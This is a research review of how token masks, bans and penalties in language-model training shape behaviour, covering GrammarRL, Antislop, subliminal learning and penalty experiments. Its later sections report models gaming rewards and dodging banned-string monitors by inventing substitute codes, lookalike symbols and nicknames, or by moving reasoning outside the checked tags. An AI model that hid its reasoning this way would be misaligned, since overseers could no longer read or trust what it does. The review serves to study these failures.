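Tuccio and colleagues developed GrammarRL, a method that masks every rollout. The method is meant to improve the content of outputs whose form a grammar already guarantees, without using labelled answers. They tested it on three tasks. The first is to translate English sentences into glosses from a list of 16,120, where each gloss is a capitalised word that stands for a sign in American Sign Language. The second is to assign a scientific abstract to a field and subfield, and the third is to extract named entities, such as people, organisations and places, from a sentence. The last two tasks require JSON output with values from fixed lists.

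For each input x, the model produces three random samples under the grammar, plus the best output from beam search, which extends several partial outputs in parallel and returns the most probable complete one. A frozen copy of the original model then scores each candidate y in two ways. The direct reward is the average log-probability of the candidate's tokens given the input, so it is low for outputs that are unlikely under the original model. The reverse reward is the average log-probability of the input's tokens given the candidate, which is high when the candidate preserves enough information to reconstruct the input.

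The total reward is

r(x, y) = (1 − λ) × direct / σ₁ + λ × reverse / σ₂,

where σ₁ and σ₂ put the two rewards on a similar scale and λ is normally 0.5. A candidate's advantage A is its reward minus the average reward of the other three. The update minimises the average over the four candidates of

−A log π(y | x) + β [log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)],

where π is the model in training, π₀ the frozen copy and β is 0.02. All probabilities in the rewards and the loss are unmasked. The term multiplied by β is a KL term.

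The table gives the scores of three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gloss task uses BLEU, and the other tasks use F1, which penalizes both missed and wrong labels. In every column except "Untrained, beam", the model takes the most probable permitted token at each step.

| Task and model | Untrained | Untrained, beam | Direct reward only | Reverse reward only | Both rewards |
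|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glosses, 1B | 0.342 | 0.390 | 0.456 | 0.554 | 0.570 |
| Glosses, 3B | 0.628 | 0.663 | 0.648 | 0.685 | 0.686 |
| Glosses, 8B | 0.611 | 0.632 | 0.681 | 0.744 | 0.754 |
| Abstracts, 1B | 0.384 | 0.385 | 0.288 | 0.309 | 0.394 |
| Abstracts, 3B | 0.442 | 0.457 | 0.437 | 0.526 | 0.492 |
| Abstracts, 8B | 0.478 | 0.512 | 0.513 | 0.622 | 0.560 |
| Entities, 1B | 0.435 | 0.590 | 0.597 | 0.548 | 0.578 |
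| Entities, 3B | 0.681 | 0.819 | 0.787 | 0.773 | 0.812 |
| Entities, 8B | 0.752 | 0.857 | 0.861 | 0.597 | 0.787 |

Training with both rewards improved on the untrained model in all nine cases, by 9.8 points on average. Training with either reward alone sometimes made the model worse. Tuccio and colleagues trained each configuration once and evaluated it on ten random test sets, so their error margins reflect the choice of test examples but not variation between training runs. The gain of 0.228 on glosses for the 1B model is too large for that variation to matter much, but the gain of 0.010 on abstracts could easily be due to chance.

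In one gloss example, the untrained 1B model starts its output with "THE", to which it gives a probability of 0.82. No gloss consists of "THE" alone, so the grammar forces the model to complete the word as "THEREFORE-DESC", using tokens to which it gives almost no probability. It makes this mistake twice in one sentence. The trained model avoids the mistake, and its output scores 80 on a 100-point BLEU scale, up from 57 before training. This fits the earlier prediction that training under a mask steers a model away from positions where the mask hurts its output. Beam search, which looks ahead to avoid such mistakes, helped much less after training and made the glosses slightly worse.

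Tuccio and colleagues tested their models only with the grammar enforced, so it is unknown whether the models would write valid output without it. They note that a new grammar would require retraining.

### Shortcuts that the grammar permits

To see what each reward encourages, Tuccio and colleagues counted errors in the 1B model's output at different values of λ. With the direct reward alone, the model left empty 23.7% of the entity fields that should have contained a name, compared with 8.6% before training. An empty field is always valid and loses little probability, but it gives no information about the sentence. In the gloss task, the same reward led the model to use a generic gloss, "X", 115 times per 2,000 sentences, compared with 51 times with the reverse reward alone. In one example, an output with three Xs received almost the same direct reward as the correct translation, although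 its BLEU score was only 11.

The reverse reward had the opposite effect, cutting the share of wrongly empty fields to 2.1%. But the model's F1 score was lower than with the direct reward, probably because it filled fields that should have stayed empty or chose the wrong names. In the gloss task, "THERE-DESC" appeared 140 times, compared with 33 under the direct reward, and "THEREFORE-DESC" appeared 36 times, compared with 7. The direct reward discourages these traps because it counts the tiny unmasked probabilities of the forced tokens, which the reverse reward ignores. Training did cause the rise in empty fields, but without counts for the untrained model, it isn't clear whether training also made the trap words and Xs more common or just failed to remove them.

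The worst result was on entities with the 8B model, where training on the reverse reward alone reduced F1 from 0.752 to 0.597. Overfilled fields are a plausible cause here too, but the error counts cover only the 1B model.

These shortcuts exploit the reward, because the model received more reward for doing the task worse, but they do not evade the grammar. The grammar exists to keep out malformed text, and it always allowed an empty field or an X, neither of which carries forbidden content. The experiment does show that when the reward favours a degenerate output that the grammar permits, reinforcement learning can find and amplify it, even with only four candidates per input.

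The reverse reward also rewards the model for packing information about the input into a restricted vocabulary, which could lead it to develop a code. For example, a wrong name in an entity field might raise the reward if it hinted at what the sentence was about. But the frozen copy does the decoding and never learns new conventions, so a hint can raise the reward only through associations the copy already has. No one has examined the wrong names for such hints. The outputs are also short labels or translations with no written reasoning, so the experiment can't show whether a model would hide steps that it needs to reach an answer.

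### Recommending items from a fixed catalogue

Many examples of reinforcement learning under a mask now come from recommendation systems. In these systems, a language model reads the items a user has chosen and writes the code of the next item to recommend. In *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026), each code has three symbols with 256 possible values each, which gives almost 17 million combinations. The mask permits only the combinations that belong to a real item, and training uses GRPO on groups of 16 valid candidates.

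These systems always run with the mask on, so their developers have little reason to test them without it. *Difficulty-Aware Semantic-ID Optimization for Generative Recommendation* (2026), for example, uses the same mask for training and evaluation, and reports one run per setting. If the mask is permanent, teaching the model what it excludes may be wasteful. In *Constraint-Aware Training*, Kim (2026) found that models trained on a synthetic task by ordinary imitation predicted better when the loss included the mask, which made the loss ignore invalid tokens.

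Training on valid item codes can be unstable. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models*, compared six update rules on Amazon purchase data. With one type of model, four of the six collapsed on at least two of the three datasets. Collapse meant that the share of users for whom the right item was in the top ten fell by more than two percentage points and training stopped. They attribute this to the update rules. For example, when a bad candidate has become more probable since the rollouts, the GRPO update that lowers its probability grows without limit. Their own rule caps the size of that update and never collapsed in this comparison.

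The collapses are weak evidence that masking itself destabilises training, although "naive" masking did make updates erratic in the strategy game. All six rules shared the same decoding constraints, and there was no unmasked control. The model in this comparison also picks each item as a single symbol instead of spelling out a code, so a mask presumably has little to exclude.

*Beyond Fixed Depths and Widths* (2026) describes a system more relevant to substitution. The model writes items as words, and one item can have several valid names. Imitation training teaches only one of them, but the reinforcement learning reward is the same for any valid name, just as a mathematics reward is the same for "Wait" and "Hold on" if both lead to the right answer. According to the study, reinforcement learning aligns the model with all the valid names, so the search keeps more of the correct paths. However,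 the names are not replacements for a banned one.

A mask on tokens from other languages would be a closer parallel to a word ban, since a model could express the same thought in the permitted language. No published experiment appears to train a reasoning model this way. *DeepSeek-V3.2* comes closest, reporting that top-p sampling, with the same truncation mask reapplied in the loss, helped keep the model's language consistent during training. However, that mask removes improbable tokens in any language. The paper gives no figures for the effect, and training also rewarded consistent language, so the mask's contribution is unclear.

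### When the KL term ignores the mask

Masked rollouts can also raise the probability a model assigns to the banned token. The best-known case involves the end token, which a model writes to finish its answer. To enforce a minimum length, developers block this token until the answer is long enough. Many training programs subtract the KL term from the reward. They estimate it from the sampled tokens as log p − log p₀, where p is the model's probability for the token and p₀ is the reference copy's.

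*Negative KL-divergence RLHF implementation*, a discussion on Hugging Face's forum, explains a problem with blocking the end token. While that token is blocked, the model can give it a very high probability and every other token a very low one. The mask removes the end token and rescales the rest, so the text doesn't change. But each sampled token's probability before masking is now much lower than under the reference copy, so the estimated KL penalty becomes negative and adds to the reward.

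Suppose the model gives the end token a probability of 0.99 where the reference copy gives it almost zero. Each sampled token is then 100 times less probable under the model than under the reference copy, and contributes −4.6 to the estimate. With a coefficient of 0.02, 50 such tokens would add 4.6 to the reward, several times the typical reward for a correct answer. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* warns that exploiting such a flaw can be much easier for the model than learning the task, and recommends sampling with no minimum length and no top-k or top-p truncation.

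Whether training finds this loophole depends on whether the KL term is part of the reward or the loss. If it is part of the reward, the update has no direct evidence that raising the blocked token's probability helps, because no rollout contains that token. The model would have to drift into the loophole. In GrammarRL the term is part of the loss and pushes the model there directly. Its gradient lowers the log-probability of every candidate equally, however close the model still is to the frozen copy. Under a mask, this lowers the total probability of the permitted tokens, as a positive baseline does. In the "Wait" example, the term would raise the banned word's logit by 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012 per step of size 1.

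This calculation assumes that the training code follows the published formula exactly, and the reward term could easily outweigh such a small effect. Testing the model with the grammar still enforced would not show whether the effect is present. Masking both distributions in the KL term removes the problem. Without that masking, a developer who removes a minimum length after training could find that the model ends its answers immediately, even though every rollout it trained on was long enough.

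## Fine-tuning and distillation on text written under a ban

Masked text can also change a model's weights without any reward, when a developer generates text under a ban and trains a model to imitate it. The gradient worked out earlier implies that an unmasked loss will then push the banned word's probability towards zero. Paech and colleagues come closest to testing this, because they trained models on data collected under a ban and then let them write without it. But their method, Antislop, goes beyond imitation, because it also records the word the model would have produced without the ban and trains directly against it.

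### How Antislop turns blocked words into training pairs

"Slop" is slang for the stock phrases that make machine writing recognisable. Antislop first has a model write 2,000 stories from prompts posted on Reddit. It counts the words and short phrases in them, compares the counts with those in human writing, and puts the most overused ones on a ban list. The model then writes a second set of stories while the backtracking sampler described earlier enforces the list.

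Suppose the name "Elara" is banned and a story begins "Once upon a time, Princess Elara". The sampler goes back to the start of the name and multiplies the probability of its first token by 10^(−10s), where s is a ban strength between 0 and 1. At full strength the factor is one in ten billion, which effectively masks the token. The sampler then draws again, using a min-p filter that removes every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's.

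Lower strengths let a banned word through when nothing else fits. In an example from Paech and colleagues, a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving. The model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next candidate, "Mural", 0.0005. With the strength s at 0.2, "Tapestry" drops to 0.0099, which is still about 20 times as likely as "Mural". A min-p threshold of 0.1 therefore removes "Mural", and the sampler writes "Tapestry". With s at 0.4, the sampler removed about 90% of the banned patterns from ordinary stories but let them through when a prompt explicitly asked for them.

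Each time the sampler backtracks, it saves a training example containing the prompt and the story so far, the rejected token that would have started the banned pattern, and the chosen tokens, which are the alternatives that passed the min-p filter. For the princess, the rejected token is "Elara" and the chosen ones are "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde". The published settings skip any example with fewer than four chosen tokens and thin out examples of the most frequent violations. The same restricted sampler generated the story leading up to the final token, but the loss applies only to that token.

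### The training loss

Paech and colleagues call their training method final token preference optimisation, or FTPO. It works on logits. For a chosen token c and the rejected token r, let Δ be the logit of c minus the logit of r. The pair contributes

w × log(1 + exp(m − Δ)), where w = (m − Δ)/m, capped between 0 and 1,

and the preference loss is the sum of these contributions over the chosen tokens, divided by the sum of their weights w. The margin m is 2 by default.

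In the running example, "Wait" has a probability of 0.6 and "So" has 0.3, so the gap Δ is log(0.3/0.6) = −0.69. The weight is then 1, and the loss pushes "So" up and "Wait" down. When the gap reaches 2, "So" is about 7.4 times as likely as "Wait", the weight is zero, and the loss stops pushing. If "Thus" also reaches the margin, "Wait" has at most about 6% of the probability. Simply training the model to imitate masked text would keep pushing "Wait" down well beyond this point. FTPO only makes the word uncommon, which limits the damage to the rest of the model.

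Two further terms anchor the logits to their original values. One covers the chosen and rejected tokens. It lets each logit move by 0.5 in either direction at no cost and penalises the square of any further movement, with a weight of 0.05. The other covers the rest of the vocabulary and penalises the square of any movement at all, with a weight of 0.4. The total loss is

L = L(preference) + 0.05 × L(chosen and rejected) + 0.4 × L(all other tokens).

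Paech and colleagues avoid the more usual KL penalty because it compares probabilities, which must sum to one. A large drop in the probability of "Elara" therefore changes the probability of every other token, and a KL penalty would then change logits unrelated to names.

They tested the safeguards by changing them one at a time on Gemma 3 12B. The default settings lowered the rejected token's logit by 3.93 on average and raised the chosen tokens' logits by 1.23, which together reduced the odds of the rejected token relative to a chosen one by a factor of about 170. Other logits moved by only 0.26. Raising the margin to 16, which effectively disables the automatic stop, made the model repeat single words and lowered its writing score from 67.8 to 19.6. Removing the anchor on the chosen and rejected tokens lowered the score to 39.7. Making that anchor eight times as strong protected the writing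 but cut suppression from 84.5% to 55.9%.

### Suppression and writing quality

For comparison, Paech and colleagues also trained Gemma on the same data with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method that raises the probability of a preferred continuation relative to a rejected one, measured against the original model. It uses only one chosen token per example. The table gives the results with no sampler in place. GPT-5 graded the writing from 0 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4 graded stories of about 30,000 tokens, and the diversity score is relative to the untrained model.

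| Training and size of ban list | Banned patterns removed (%) | Writing quality | Long stories | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 | 92.4 | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101.1 |
| FTPO, 4,000 | 90.2 | 67.3 | 49.4 | 97.7 |
| FTPO, 8,000 | 83.4 | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95.1 |
| DPO, 2,000 | 82.0 | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91.0 |
| DPO, 4,000 | 80.6 | 58.2 | 34.8 | 81.9 |
| DPO, 8,000 | 81.4 | 54.6 | 26.9 | 73.9 |

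The sampler alone removes every listed pattern without hurting the writing, while plain token banning lowers the score to 28 at 8,000 patterns. Paech and colleagues report that token banning is already unusable at 2,000.

DPO can do less damage to writing quality than these runs suggest. They used a β of 0.1, the setting that controls how strongly DPO holds the model to its original behaviour. With β at 1 and a list of 1,000 banned patterns, writing quality fell by less than 1%, but DPO removed only 74.7% of the patterns, compared with 94.4% for FTPO on the same data.

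After FTPO with the 2,000-pattern list, Gemma's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 59.0% to 55.9%. With the 8,000-pattern list it did not fall, so part of the difference may be variation between runs. Training damaged Llama 3.3 70B more easily, so Paech and colleagues trained only its output layer. This removed 66% of the patterns on a list of 1,000.

These are the clearest published results in which a ban enforced by a sampler became a preference in the model's weights. The trained Gemma avoided most of the listed words even when the sampler no longer banned them. It could still write a banned phrase when prompted for a story that used the phrase exactly three times.

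The experiment doesn't show how much of this the model would have learned from the restricted text alone. Every example identifies the rejected token, so the loss lowers that token's logit directly, much as a penalty would. Isolating the effect of the text would require fine-tuning the model on the sampler's finished stories with an ordinary imitation loss, which Paech and colleagues did not do.

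### Whether new stock phrases replaced the old ones

A model that can no longer call every heroine Elara might start overusing another name, such as Madelyne. Paech and colleagues' program recounts overused phrases after the restricted round, and they explain in a configuration file comment that extra rounds catch slop that emerges once the first set is banned. But the settings they published for the 2,000-pattern list add no new patterns in later rounds, and they don't report how many new overused patterns appeared. Their suppression figures count only patterns already on the list.

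The diversity score also can't show whether a model has adopted new stock phrases. It averages six measures of how many different words or word sequences occur in a given amount of text. The score falls when a model repeats itself, and the drop to 73.9 under DPO is a clear sign of that. But if "Madelyne" replaced every "Elara" in a text where it had not appeared before, the number of different words would stay the same, and so would the score. A diversity of 95 to 101 is therefore compatible with a new set of stock phrases.

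Another comparison gives some evidence against wholesale replacement. Paech and colleagues ranked the 200 most overused words and phrases of many models and several human authors, then grouped the lists by how similar their rankings were. The FTPO-trained Gemma came out closer to the human authors than any other model did. Models share some clichés, such as "flickered", which is among the most overused words of nearly all the 67 models surveyed. If the trained Gemma had simply fallen back on other models' clichés, it would probably have stayed grouped with them. But the comparison uses only ranks, not the degree of overuse, so one new name used a thousand times too often would hardly affect it.

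The training method should spread the replacements out, because it raises the probability of four or more alternatives at once and the published settings slightly reduce the number of examples in which the same alternatives recur. Distilling ordinary masked text involves neither safeguard. The mask leaves the ratios between the permitted tokens unchanged, so whichever name came second to "Elara" becomes the most common one in the training data.

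### Training a model to reword

Researchers were banning words to produce training data well before Antislop. Hu, Rudinger and colleagues (2019) built *PARABANK*, a corpus of English paraphrases, with a Czech-to-English translation model. They already had an English translation of each Czech sentence, and they banned the model from using some of the words in it so that it had to express the same meaning differently.

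A ban on "occur" changed "How often do earthquakes occur?" to "How often are earthquakes happening?" A ban on "okay" and "anything" changed "It didn't mean anything, okay?" to "It meant nothing, all right?" Some settings also banned other forms of a banned word, to discourage trivial changes. Adding a French-English corpus brought the total to 79.5 million English sentences with about four paraphrases each.

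Human raters scored how well the paraphrases preserved meaning, on a scale from 0 to 100. The Czech model scored 79.6 without a ban and 78.7 when the ban covered the first three words of the reference at the start of the sentence. About 82% of its sentences were fluent in both cases. Forbidding three of the more common words anywhere in the sentence reduced the meaning score to 66.7 and the share of fluent sentences to 65.5%. The harm therefore depended on which words the ban removed, as it did in the studies of masked reasoning and code.

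Hu and colleagues then trained a new model on more than 50 million pairs from the corpus, with the original English sentence as input and a paraphrase as the target. Tested without a ban, it scored 86.3 for meaning, compared with 81.9 for the translation model on the same 100 sentences. It had learned to reword from text largely produced under bans, though the corpus also includes paraphrases written with no ban or with a required word. Some outputs were loose. The model turned "Hey, it's nothing to be ashamed of" into "Oh, hey, it's no big deal", but also into "Hey, there's nothing you can do about it."

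The new model also stayed closer to the original wording than the translation model did, with a BLEU overlap of 44.4 against 33.9. It had not learned to avoid any particular word, and its training data did little to teach this, because a word banned in one sentence was usually allowed in the next. With a fixed ban list, the same words would be missing from all the training text and the same replacements would appear in their place, so a student model trained on that text could learn both to avoid the words and which substitutes to use.

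### Where models get "wait" from

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) present evidence in *Inherited, Not Invented* that students pick up such habits from their teachers. They traced the word "wait" through the training histories of open models, counting it in answers to the MATH-500 problems for 120 released or final models, which they call endpoints. Where possible, they compared each model with its base model.

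Kou and colleagues first looked at 18 runs in which reinforcement learning started directly from a base model that almost never wrote "wait". Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the runs the word stayed below 0.05 occurrences per 1,000 tokens. Open-Reasoner-Zero, trained from the base model Qwen2.5-32B, went from solving 10.8% of problems to 91.4% and wrote "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens. "Hmm", "hold on" and "let me check" did not take its place. The other run, from Qwen3-4B, ended at 0.29 occurrences per 1,000 tokens. The researchers suspect that this base model had seen reasoning text during pretraining.

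Fine-tuning on reasoning traces, the written-out solutions of other reasoning models, had the opposite effect. Of 14 models fine-tuned on such traces from bases that did not use the word "wait", 13 began using it. DeepSeek's distilled model from the same Qwen2.5-32B base writes it 3.25 times per 1,000 tokens. The exception, NVIDIA's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, rarely writes "wait" and opens sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead. Kou and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the exact form of the marker comes from the traces.

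If that is right, a student trained on a teacher's masked text should learn the teacher's substitutes. If the teacher can't write "wait" and rechecks with "hold on" instead, the student would do the same, even with no mask and no reward for evasion. The same would apply to a misspelling or an odd symbol if it appeared often enough in the training text. This could look like learned evasion, although the student would only be copying what its teacher wrote.

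This remains an extrapolation, because Kou and colleagues did not train any model on text written under a ban. Their main comparison is observational, and the models differ in much more than whether their training data contained "wait". It can show at which stage of training the word appeared, but cannot link it to particular examples.

The researchers also ran a small controlled experiment that comes closer to a ban. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which almost never writes "wait" before fine-tuning, on three versions of 512 correct solutions. One version had sentences that opened with "Wait,", one replaced that word with "Next,", and one deleted it. The model trained on the first version wrote "wait" 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens, and the model trained on the version with deletions wrote it 0.03 times. A few hundred examples were therefore enough to teach the habit, and removing one word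 from them prevented it. But the base model had no preference for "wait" to unlearn, and because the word was deleted after the solutions were written, the teacher never had to find substitutes for it.

Further reinforcement learning then erased the installed word. After 400 steps, the model never wrote "wait" in three million tokens, while its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. The word disappeared just as completely when Kou and colleagues raised the token limit from 3,072 to 8,192, which suggests that the cause was not the lack of reward for long answers that hit the limit. In the published training run of OLMo-3, an open model that had picked up the word before reinforcement learning began, the word's frequency instead rose from 4.9 to 12.4 per 1,000 tokens. A substitute inherited from text written under a ban could likewise spread or vanish in later training, depending on the recipe.

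### A warning about model judges

To find out whether a student model still rechecks its work using different words, a researcher has to recognise rechecks without relying on "wait". Researchers usually take the shortcut of asking another language model. Kou and colleagues tested this method on 60 sentences from early and late in OLMo-3's reinforcement learning. A panel of ten annotators agreed on a label for each sentence, and two judge models labelled the same sentences.

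The share of sentences that human annotators labeled as revising earlier work rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. The main judge's labels showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9), because this judge labeled far too many sentences in the early text as revisions. The second judge's labels showed a rise from 1.5% to 12.9%, close to the human result. Both judges agreed moderately well with the annotators on individual sentences, so a check of overall agreement would not have revealed the reversed trend. The sample is small, and the 95% interval for the human figure of 15.9% runs from 4.4% to 36.0%.

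The main judge was an older model with 7 billion parameters, and stronger judges may do better. Still, the same problem could affect Yu and colleagues' finding that a masked model keeps checking its work, because that finding depends on a single judge's labels before and after the mask. A study of students trained on masked text would need human labels for outputs from both the untrained and the trained model.

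### Traits that pass through filtered text

In all these cases, a reader could see in the training text what the student was copying. But in subliminal learning, which Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered in 2025, a student model acquires a trait from its teacher through text that never mentions the trait.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the standard design in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instruct a teacher to love a particular animal, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that this filter removed 23% to 38% of the number data in the original study. The researchers then fine-tune a student on the remaining lists, without the instruction, and ask it questions such as what its favourite animal is.

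When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was both teacher and student, the student mentioned a wolf in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on 10,000 number lists from a teacher that favored wolves, that share rose to as much as 50.4% when the student had Qwen's default system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) in both training and testing. It reached 97.9% when the student's system prompt introduced it as ChatGPT in both. Other experiments found the same kind of transfer through code and chains of thought.

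The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The rank of these matrices determines how much the student can change. With the default prompt, the wolf figure was 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. When they trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. It also mostly disappeared when the system prompt differed between training and testing. For example, the 50.4% fell to 12.9% when the test used an empty prompt. The original study found stronger and more consistent effects in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

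Transfer also usually requires the teacher and student to come from the same base model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activations in a roughly constant direction, which they call a steering vector. This shift makes the model talk about cats, but it also slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student that learns to reproduce those numbers learns a similar shift, and with it the preference for cats. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote, the transfer almost vanished. When they added the vector without the instruction, the transfer still occurred.

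The side effects on numbers differ between models, which would explain why a different student model does not pick up the trait. In one test, vectors from OLMo-3 made it worse at predicting numbers that Qwen had written. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work in which a trait did pass between different models when the training questions covered a broad range of topics.

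The student does not always acquire exactly the teacher's trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested teachers with 30 different favourite colours and found that students often moved towards related colours as well. Similarly, some of Nief and colleagues' wolf students named the wolverine.

Subliminal learning differs from the codes that a word ban might produce. Passing on its trait doesn't benefit the teacher, and no one trains it to do so. The numbers are not load-bearing, because they don't help either model reach an answer, so they are neither encoded nor steganographic reasoning under Schulz and colleagues' definitions. A code also relies on a convention that another reader could learn, whereas subliminal learning depends mainly on the two models having similar weights. Nief and colleagues warn that an attacker might still use it to plant behaviour in training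 data. The next section covers models that develop codes to avoid a penalty.

Banning words may not prevent a student model from learning the trait behind them. Suppose a teacher tends to cheat on programming tasks, and the developer masks every phrase that mentions cheating. A student with the same base model might still acquire some of the tendency from the rest of the text. The number experiments tested filtering more strictly than any word ban, since they removed all words, and the trait still sometimes passed to the student.

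The risk is probably much smaller when a model trains on its own masked text. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises earlier work that traced the transfer to a few "divergence tokens", the positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. Leaving these tokens out of the loss mostly stopped the transfer. If the teacher is the student's current weights with a mask applied, the two make identical predictions wherever the mask blocks nothing, so the teacher has no trait to pass on beyond the effect of the mask.

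In reinforcement learning, scores can also pass a model's hidden preference to a student. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student trained only on its own outputs, and a judge model with a hidden preference scored each one once. The student acquired the preference because the judge tended to give higher scores to outputs that the preference made more likely. Transfer was not detectable when the judge and student had different base models. Masking the rollouts would not prevent a preference from transferring, since the judge can still score some permitted outputs higher than others. Developers could reduce the risk by choosing a judge from another model family.

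## Experiments that penalise banned words instead of blocking them

A penalty, unlike a mask, still lets the model write the banned word, so the update can compare rollouts that contain it with rollouts that don't.

The earlier example with "Hold on" shows how this changes what training favours. In that example, "Wait" has a probability of 0.6, "Hold on" 0.02, "So" 0.28 and "Thus" 0.1. Rollouts that recheck succeed 90% of the time, compared with 70% for all others. The table gives the expected push on each logit without a ban, with a penalty of 0.5 points for writing "Wait", and with a mask. In all three cases, the baseline is the average reward from this position.

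| Condition | "Wait" | "Hold on" | "So" | "Thus" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | +0.0456 | +0.0015 | −0.0347 | −0.0124 |
| Penalty of 0.5 | −0.0744 | +0.0075 | +0.0493 | +0.0176 |
| Mask | 0 | +0.0095 | −0.0070 | −0.0025 |

The penalty pushes "Wait" down directly. It also pushes "So" up more than six times as hard as "Hold on", although "So" leads to worse answers, because any rollout without the banned word now beats the average reward. Most of the early pressure therefore teaches the model to drop the recheck rather than reword it. As "Wait" becomes rare, the average approaches what the permitted continuations earn, and only "Hold on" stays above it, which is where training under a mask starts. A larger penalty also pushes harder towards the substitute. At 1 point instead of 0.5, the push on "Hold on" would be 0.0135, stronger than under the mask.

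### From a multiplication sign to arbitrary letters

The main evidence that a word ban can lead a model to invent a code comes from penalty experiments by Skaf and colleagues. They chose three tasks on which written reasoning clearly helps, then penalised the strings that normally carry the key information. For two of the tasks, they used PPO to train Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model.

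In the first task, the model multiplies two numbers, such as 234 and 789, by breaking the problem into steps. When the list of banned strings contained only the asterisk, the model learned to write "times" instead. The researchers then added "times", "x", "by" and several others to the list, and the model switched to a multiplication dot. For the last round, they had a language model suggest about 70 symbols and synonyms for multiplication to ban. The trained model used a Unicode character that was missing from the list and looks almost the same as an ordinary asterisk. The three training runs took between one and two hours each.

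These replacements appeared in the order that the arithmetic for masks predicted. An ordinary word came first, and an obscure symbol appeared only after the researchers had banned nearly everything else.

The second task has no such synonyms. The model is told which side of a coin is up and then reads a series of flips, each described only as landing on the same side as the previous one or on a different side. It must then say which side is up at the end. The penalty first covered "Heads" and "Tails", then "Head" and "Tail", and finally the single letters "H" and "T". In successful runs, the model tracked the coin with two other letters, "R" and "L" in one run and "S" and "D" or "P" and "D" in others. Skaf and colleagues see no connection in meaning between these letters and the sides of a coin. "S" and "D" may come from "same" and "different", but if so, the model used them in a new way,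 to stand for the sides themselves.

On both tasks, a correct answer in the right format earned 1 point and a wrong one 0.1. The deduction for banned strings was

1 − exp(−k × n),

where n is the number of banned strings in the reasoning, with strings from the later lists counting slightly less, and k is 0.2 for multiplication and 0.075 for the coin. The deduction can never exceed 1 point, so it cannot completely overpower the reward for a correct answer. It also rises fastest at the start. In the multiplication task, the first banned string costs 0.18 points and the eleventh only 0.02, so removing the last few pays best. A correct answer with twelve asterisks earns about 0.09, slightly less than a wrong answer with none.

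### Whether the model used its letters

A model trained this way could have learned to solve the coin task internally and write letters that had no effect on its answer. To rule this out, Skaf and colleagues wrote the start of the reasoning themselves for 320 problems and let the trained model continue.

| Start of the reasoning | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Model writes everything itself | 98 |
| "- Flip 1:" | 98 |
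| "- Flip 1: R" | 56 |
| "- Flip 1: L" | 55 |

Supplying the line without a letter did not lower accuracy, but fixing the letter lowered it almost to 50%, the level expected from guessing. This would happen if the model reads the letter and carries it forward. A fixed "R" is right in about half of the problems, and the model would still answer those correctly. In the other half, it would start from the wrong side, track every later flip correctly and end on the wrong side. With 320 problems, chance could explain much of the remaining difference from 50%.

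The model's reasoning therefore depended on the letters. This goes further than the finding in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) that penalising a model's reasoning about misbehaviour can make that reasoning disappear while the misbehaviour continues. Reasoning that disappears from the text may have moved into the model's internal computation, where no list of banned words applies, but in the coin task it stayed in the text in another form.

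Skaf and colleagues ran this test only on the coin task. Not testing multiplication matters little, since the reasoning there looks the same as before apart from the sign.

### Names the penalty never covered

The third task tested whether a model learns more than a fixed list of replacements. Its questions are about what the characters in a short story know or believe, such as where Abigail thinks someone else will look for a briefcase. The researchers trained GenPRM-7B and penalised it for writing the characters' names in its reasoning. The test stories included names absent from training, which the model had never been penalised for writing.

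During training, the model lost 1 point for each token that was part of a banned name. A final reward combined the answer's accuracy with a score for avoiding names. At first, the researchers added these two scores, but the model ignored the question and wrote random words that weren't names. They switched to a weighted harmonic mean, which is close to zero if either score is. They also had to offset part of the KL penalty, because it favours short texts and without this change the model often stopped writing out its reasoning.

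The model quickly wrote fewer names, both those it had trained on and the new ones. Its answers got worse at first, as the names almost disappeared, then recovered as it found other ways to refer to the characters. The calculation for "So" and "Hold on" also had avoidance coming before substitution. The model later settled at an intermediate rate of using names, which incurred some penalties but kept its answers more accurate. In place of the new names, it used nicknames, initials, Chinese transliterations, different capitalisation and generic nouns, and sometimes called a character "Raz" for no apparent reason.

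The experiment shows that a model can learn to avoid a whole class of words after penalties on only some of them, but it is weaker evidence that the model learned a general code. In some of the published samples, a reader could not tell which person is which. One describes a "Mr. green" and a "Mr. ballroom" in a story about a hotel, and another treats "Mixology" as someone's name. The model could answer the questions reasonably well before training, and many of them offer only two answers, so a stable score doesn't prove that it was decoding its own nicknames. Replacing one nickname with another partway through the reasoning would have tested this.

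In earlier versions of this experiment, the model got around the penalty in two other ways. It often moved its reasoning outside the tags meant to enclose it, where the penalty did not apply, so Skaf and colleagues used a different marker to separate reasoning from answer. Their prompt had also asked for the final answer in lower case. The model began to write names in lower case too, which the string search did not recognise, and later shortened them to initials. They removed all such formatting instructions so that the prompt would not suggest a workaround.

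### How hard the codes were to find

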